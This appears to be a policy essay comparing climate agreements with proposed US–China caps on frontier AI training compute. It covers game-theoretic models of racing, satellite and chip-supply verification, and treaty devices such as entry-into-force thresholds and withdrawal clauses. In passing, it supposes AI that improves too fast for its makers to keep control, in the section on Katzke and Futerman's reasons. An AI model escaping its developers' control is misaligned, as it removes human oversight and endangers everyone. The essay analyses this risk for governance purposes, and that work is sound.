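*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests that treating China as a permanent adversary on AI could repeat a mistake that many in the climate movement made. They wrote China off as a wrecker around the time of Copenhagen, yet it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The comparison with AI may hold, but China gained from building solar factories, and it would have to give something up to accept a limit on AI.

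A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), rejects the comparison. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The post ranks outcomes for each of two countries from 1, the worst, to 4, and treats both problems as prisoner's dilemmas at first. A country gets 4 if it alone continues emitting or developing AI, 3 if both hold back, 2 if neither does, and 1 if it alone holds back. As climate damage mounts, holding back together rises to 4 and continuing alone falls to 3. The post argues that the payoffs for AI will not change this way, because a leader's advantage grows, the first country to succeed may end the contest, and rivals cannot see each other's failures as they can see a collapsing fishery.

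The climate record only partly supports the hopeful half of this argument. Climate damage has grown for thirty years, and cheap solar panels probably did more to improve the outlook than any new sense of shared interest. The gloomy half depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. The post concedes that if racing makes a loss of control likely, carrying on alone may be worth closer to 1 than to 4.

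### Seven points of comparison

| | Climate | Frontier AI | The case for refusing to go first on AI, compared with climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Many large emitters | Two countries and a few companies | Weaker |
| Gain from being ahead | Some extra industry | Possibly military and economic dominance | Stronger |
| How harm arrives | Mostly by degrees | By degrees for some harms, perhaps all at once for the worst | Stronger for the worst harms |
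| Checking compliance | Fuel use gives a good estimate | Large data centres are visible, small ones are not | Stronger |
| Speed | Decades | Months | Stronger against a long limit, weaker against talks |
| Past unfairness | Old emissions still warm the planet | Little that is comparable, but a cap could freeze a lead | Weaker for China |
| Ratification | 67 votes in the Senate | The same | About equal |

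*Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI's actors as more diverse than those in the climate talks. Both descriptions can be right, since few organisations can train a frontier model but many can use or alter one after its release. The small number of actors involved in training makes it harder to excuse waiting to accept a limit on it, because two governments can accept conditional terms on the same day.

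Being ahead matters much more in AI than it did in climate. Staying out of Kyoto might have gained a country some steel mills, but leading in AI might give it a military advantage its rivals could not overcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It also cites researchers who doubt that winning would be so decisive. Still, even a modest chance of a decisive advantage gives a government a better reason to wait for others to accept limits than most of Kyoto's critics had.

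Whether a country reduces the risk by pausing alone depends on how the harm arises. Suppose two countries each have a project with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. If both go ahead, the total risk is 19%, and if one stops, it falls to 10%. But if the danger comes only from whichever project finishes first, the risk is 10% whether or not one of them stops. Fraud and cyberattacks are more like emissions, because a country can reduce them somewhat by restraining its own companies, whatever its rivals do.

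An outsider can estimate most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can count the calculations inside a foreign data centre from a satellite. A wrong guess about a rival's AI could also do more harm than a wrong guess about its coal. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the treaty against biological weapons has no formal inspections, and that a secret Soviet programme went undetected under it until defectors exposed the programme. Until inspectors can check whether countries are keeping to a limit on AI, a government has a fair reason not to accept one alone.

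Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would soon lose so short a lead if it alone accepted an open-ended limit. But talks as slow as the climate negotiations would outlast many generations of models, so the speed of AI development is a poor reason to put off the talks themselves.

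Developing countries could argue in Kyoto that rich countries had already used up much of the room for safe emissions. American companies' use of computing power to train models has not used up anything that China needs. China's complaints are about the present, above all American controls on chips. A cap that made the American lead permanent could add a fair complaint about the future. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any such deal.

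The Senate must still approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, as in 1997. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that treaties will be infeasible in the short to medium term, and that governments should coordinate through existing institutions instead. Public opinion looks more favourable. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But respondents did not have to weigh this against falling share prices or a Chinese lead, and senators would hear a great deal about both. China would have good reason to doubt an American signature until the Senate had voted, as other governments should have doubted it in Kyoto.

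### Why beliefs about the risk matter so much

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is a trust dilemma (the same as the assurance pattern) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, two countries get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, since it would get 10 instead of the 2 it would get by racing.

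Holding back can be the better choice even if a side is unsure that its rival will do the same. If the rival holds back with probability p, the average payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is therefore better if p is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth 12, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of assurance would give either a reason to hold back.

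Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for a low figure. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be overpowered might attack the leader's data centres first, or steal its research. AI that could suddenly defeat every army would probably have improved too fast for its makers to keep control of it. And if they did keep control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

These are good reasons to fear a sudden leap. They are weaker if AI improves steadily, bringing faster growth and better weapons each year, because a leader would then have a lot to gain and less to fear. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They also describe how a government might race despite knowing the danger. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and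 a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, will go ahead if it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control.

Roussel and colleagues express the disputed belief as a number. They value a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control at C, which can be much larger than 1. They assume that a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version of their model, with two evenly matched countries, shows the effect of this number. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. If only one races, it is sure to get there first, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing alone therefore beats a joint pause if C is below about 2.3, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is higher, they are in the assurance pattern, where each prefers a joint pause but would still race if the other did, because the rival's system could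 cause the catastrophe anyway.

If the risk from racing were 5% instead of 15%, the dividing line for C would be 9 instead of 2.3. So if two governments both set C at 5, one that put the risk at 15% would keep to a joint pause, while one that put it at 5% would cheat on it. The full model also includes a case that matches none of the climate patterns, in which the leader does best to pause even though a country behind it races in the hope of overtaking.

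Roussel and colleagues think agreement is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the risk as serious, and they cite open letters and polls. These show what scientists and voters think, but the American president has answered such warnings by saying that AI will do more good than bad. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. But both governments would have to believe in the dangers, and each would have to know that the other did.

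### A binding limit and how to check it

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti called for a ban without waiting for another warning. Aaron Scher and colleagues had already drafted a treaty in 2025, and *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its own plan on it. The treaty would cap training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the cap. People could keep using existing models.

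*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposed caps on AI training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model is among the most powerful. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could control the chips they know about, if necessary by cutting the power. They could also track new chips, because few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The hard part is finding chips that a government has hidden.

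Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Nobody can fully rule out that a government is hiding a site with even 100,000 chips, though a site that large would be difficult to conceal.

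Whether this matters depends on the cap. Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |

The strict cap would be very hard to check, since someone could break it in a month at a site that looks like a hotel. The looser cap would be much easier to check but would allow far more powerful models. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also don't address how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

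Better methods would weaken either cap over time. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁷ would allow abilities that once needed eight times that much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep adjusting such caps and eventually add tests of what models can do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, would also restrict some research, and lists 28 ways to check this, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. The climate treaties did not face quite the same problem, because better technology does not make a tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful.

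### Climate devices applied to a compute cap

Suppose the United States and China consider a joint cap of 10²⁷ calculations, with American developers about to reach it and Chinese developers seven months behind. Under a version of New Zealand's double conditionality, both governments would sign in January. The United States would open its largest data centres to inspectors and observe the cap immediately. China's limit would start in August and would lapse if the inspectors reported an American breach.

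China would risk little, since it could watch American behaviour for seven months before its own limit applied. The United States would give up its lead in return for a promise, and senators who objected to Kyoto's timing would surely object to this. The arrangement could also fail in July if China alleged a breach, because someone both governments accepted would have to rule on it within weeks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could replace trust. Agreeing on the signs in advance would help, but only if both sides could observe them.

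Even if both limits started in January, the cap would in practice still constrain the leader first, because it would not stop Chinese developers until they had caught up.

An entry-into-force threshold would at least keep the United States or China from being legally bound alone, but it would have to name both countries. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, China has about 1.1 million of the world's some 20 million frontier AI chips, or 6%, though some chips without a known owner may be there too. If the treaty followed Kyoto's model and required ratification by countries with 55% of the chips, it could therefore take effect without China, and American senators would have no assurance that both countries would be bound. Before the treaty took effect, governments would only have to check ratifications and draw up lists of chips.

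Naming both countries would also give each a veto, and China could ask for looser chip controls in return for ratifying, as Russia sought better trade terms for ratifying Kyoto. Delay would be more dangerous than it was with Kyoto, because companies would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before the cap began. The treaty would need a temporary freeze while legislatures voted, and the two countries would again face the question of who accepts it first. Still, this device suits AI better than the others do, because it requires only two ratifications.

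If two governments copied the Paris Agreement, each would announce the largest training run it would allow in the coming year, since five-year pledges would be far too slow for AI. Inspectors would compare the announcements with power use and chip records, and neither country would have to go first. But each could announce a limit above anything its companies had planned, much as several countries set climate targets that current trends were already going to meet. A weak climate pledge prevents a little warming if it has any effect, but if the danger from AI comes from crossing a threshold, two weak pledges could only get both sides used to inspections, though that might be useful later.

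The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, with random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors catch one cheater in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain from cheating. That may work for a company hoping to save money, but no penalty would be large enough to deter a government that expected to win a permanent advantage.

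Trade measures would let a group of countries go first and put pressure on those outside it, as the EU is trying to do with its border charge. The members would accept the cap and refuse to sell advanced chips and chip-making machines to countries that had not. Customs officers and manufacturers would check shipments. But the United States already denies China its best chips, so it has less left to threaten, and could perhaps get further by offering to relax the controls if China joined. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Cutting off more chips might lead China to put still more effort into making its own, which inspectors would find harder to track. Border checks would also do little to control finished models, which anyone can download if the developer publishes them.

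All this assumes that the outsider is China. If the United States stayed out, the home countries of ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could in theory cut off its supplies, but they depend on it for security and are very unlikely to try.

### Leaving the agreement

Before joining a treaty, governments want to know how they can leave it, and Finke's proposal concentrates on this. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a compute cap, that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that reputational damage would be the main penalty for cheating. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which the cap could safely rise. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

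A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a case in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time it finished. They would have a little more time while the outsider trained its model. Four months is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

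A short notice period makes an agreement safer to join, because a country can leave quickly if another starts to overtake it. It also makes the other members' promises less reliable, because they can leave quickly too. When Canada left Kyoto, its extra emissions did the other parties hardly any harm. But if China left a compute cap, the United States would have four months to respond, which is less than the lead it might have given up by joining.

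The notice period also protects members less well against one another than against outsiders. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for the largest data centres, which draw a gigawatt or more, is 12 months. China could start building one eight months before giving notice and finish on the day it became free to use the site. If the United States started building only when it received the notice, it would finish eight months after China. Satellites would easily see the site, which would be a hundred times larger than the smallest they reliably detect, but building it would not break any rule if the agreement capped only training.
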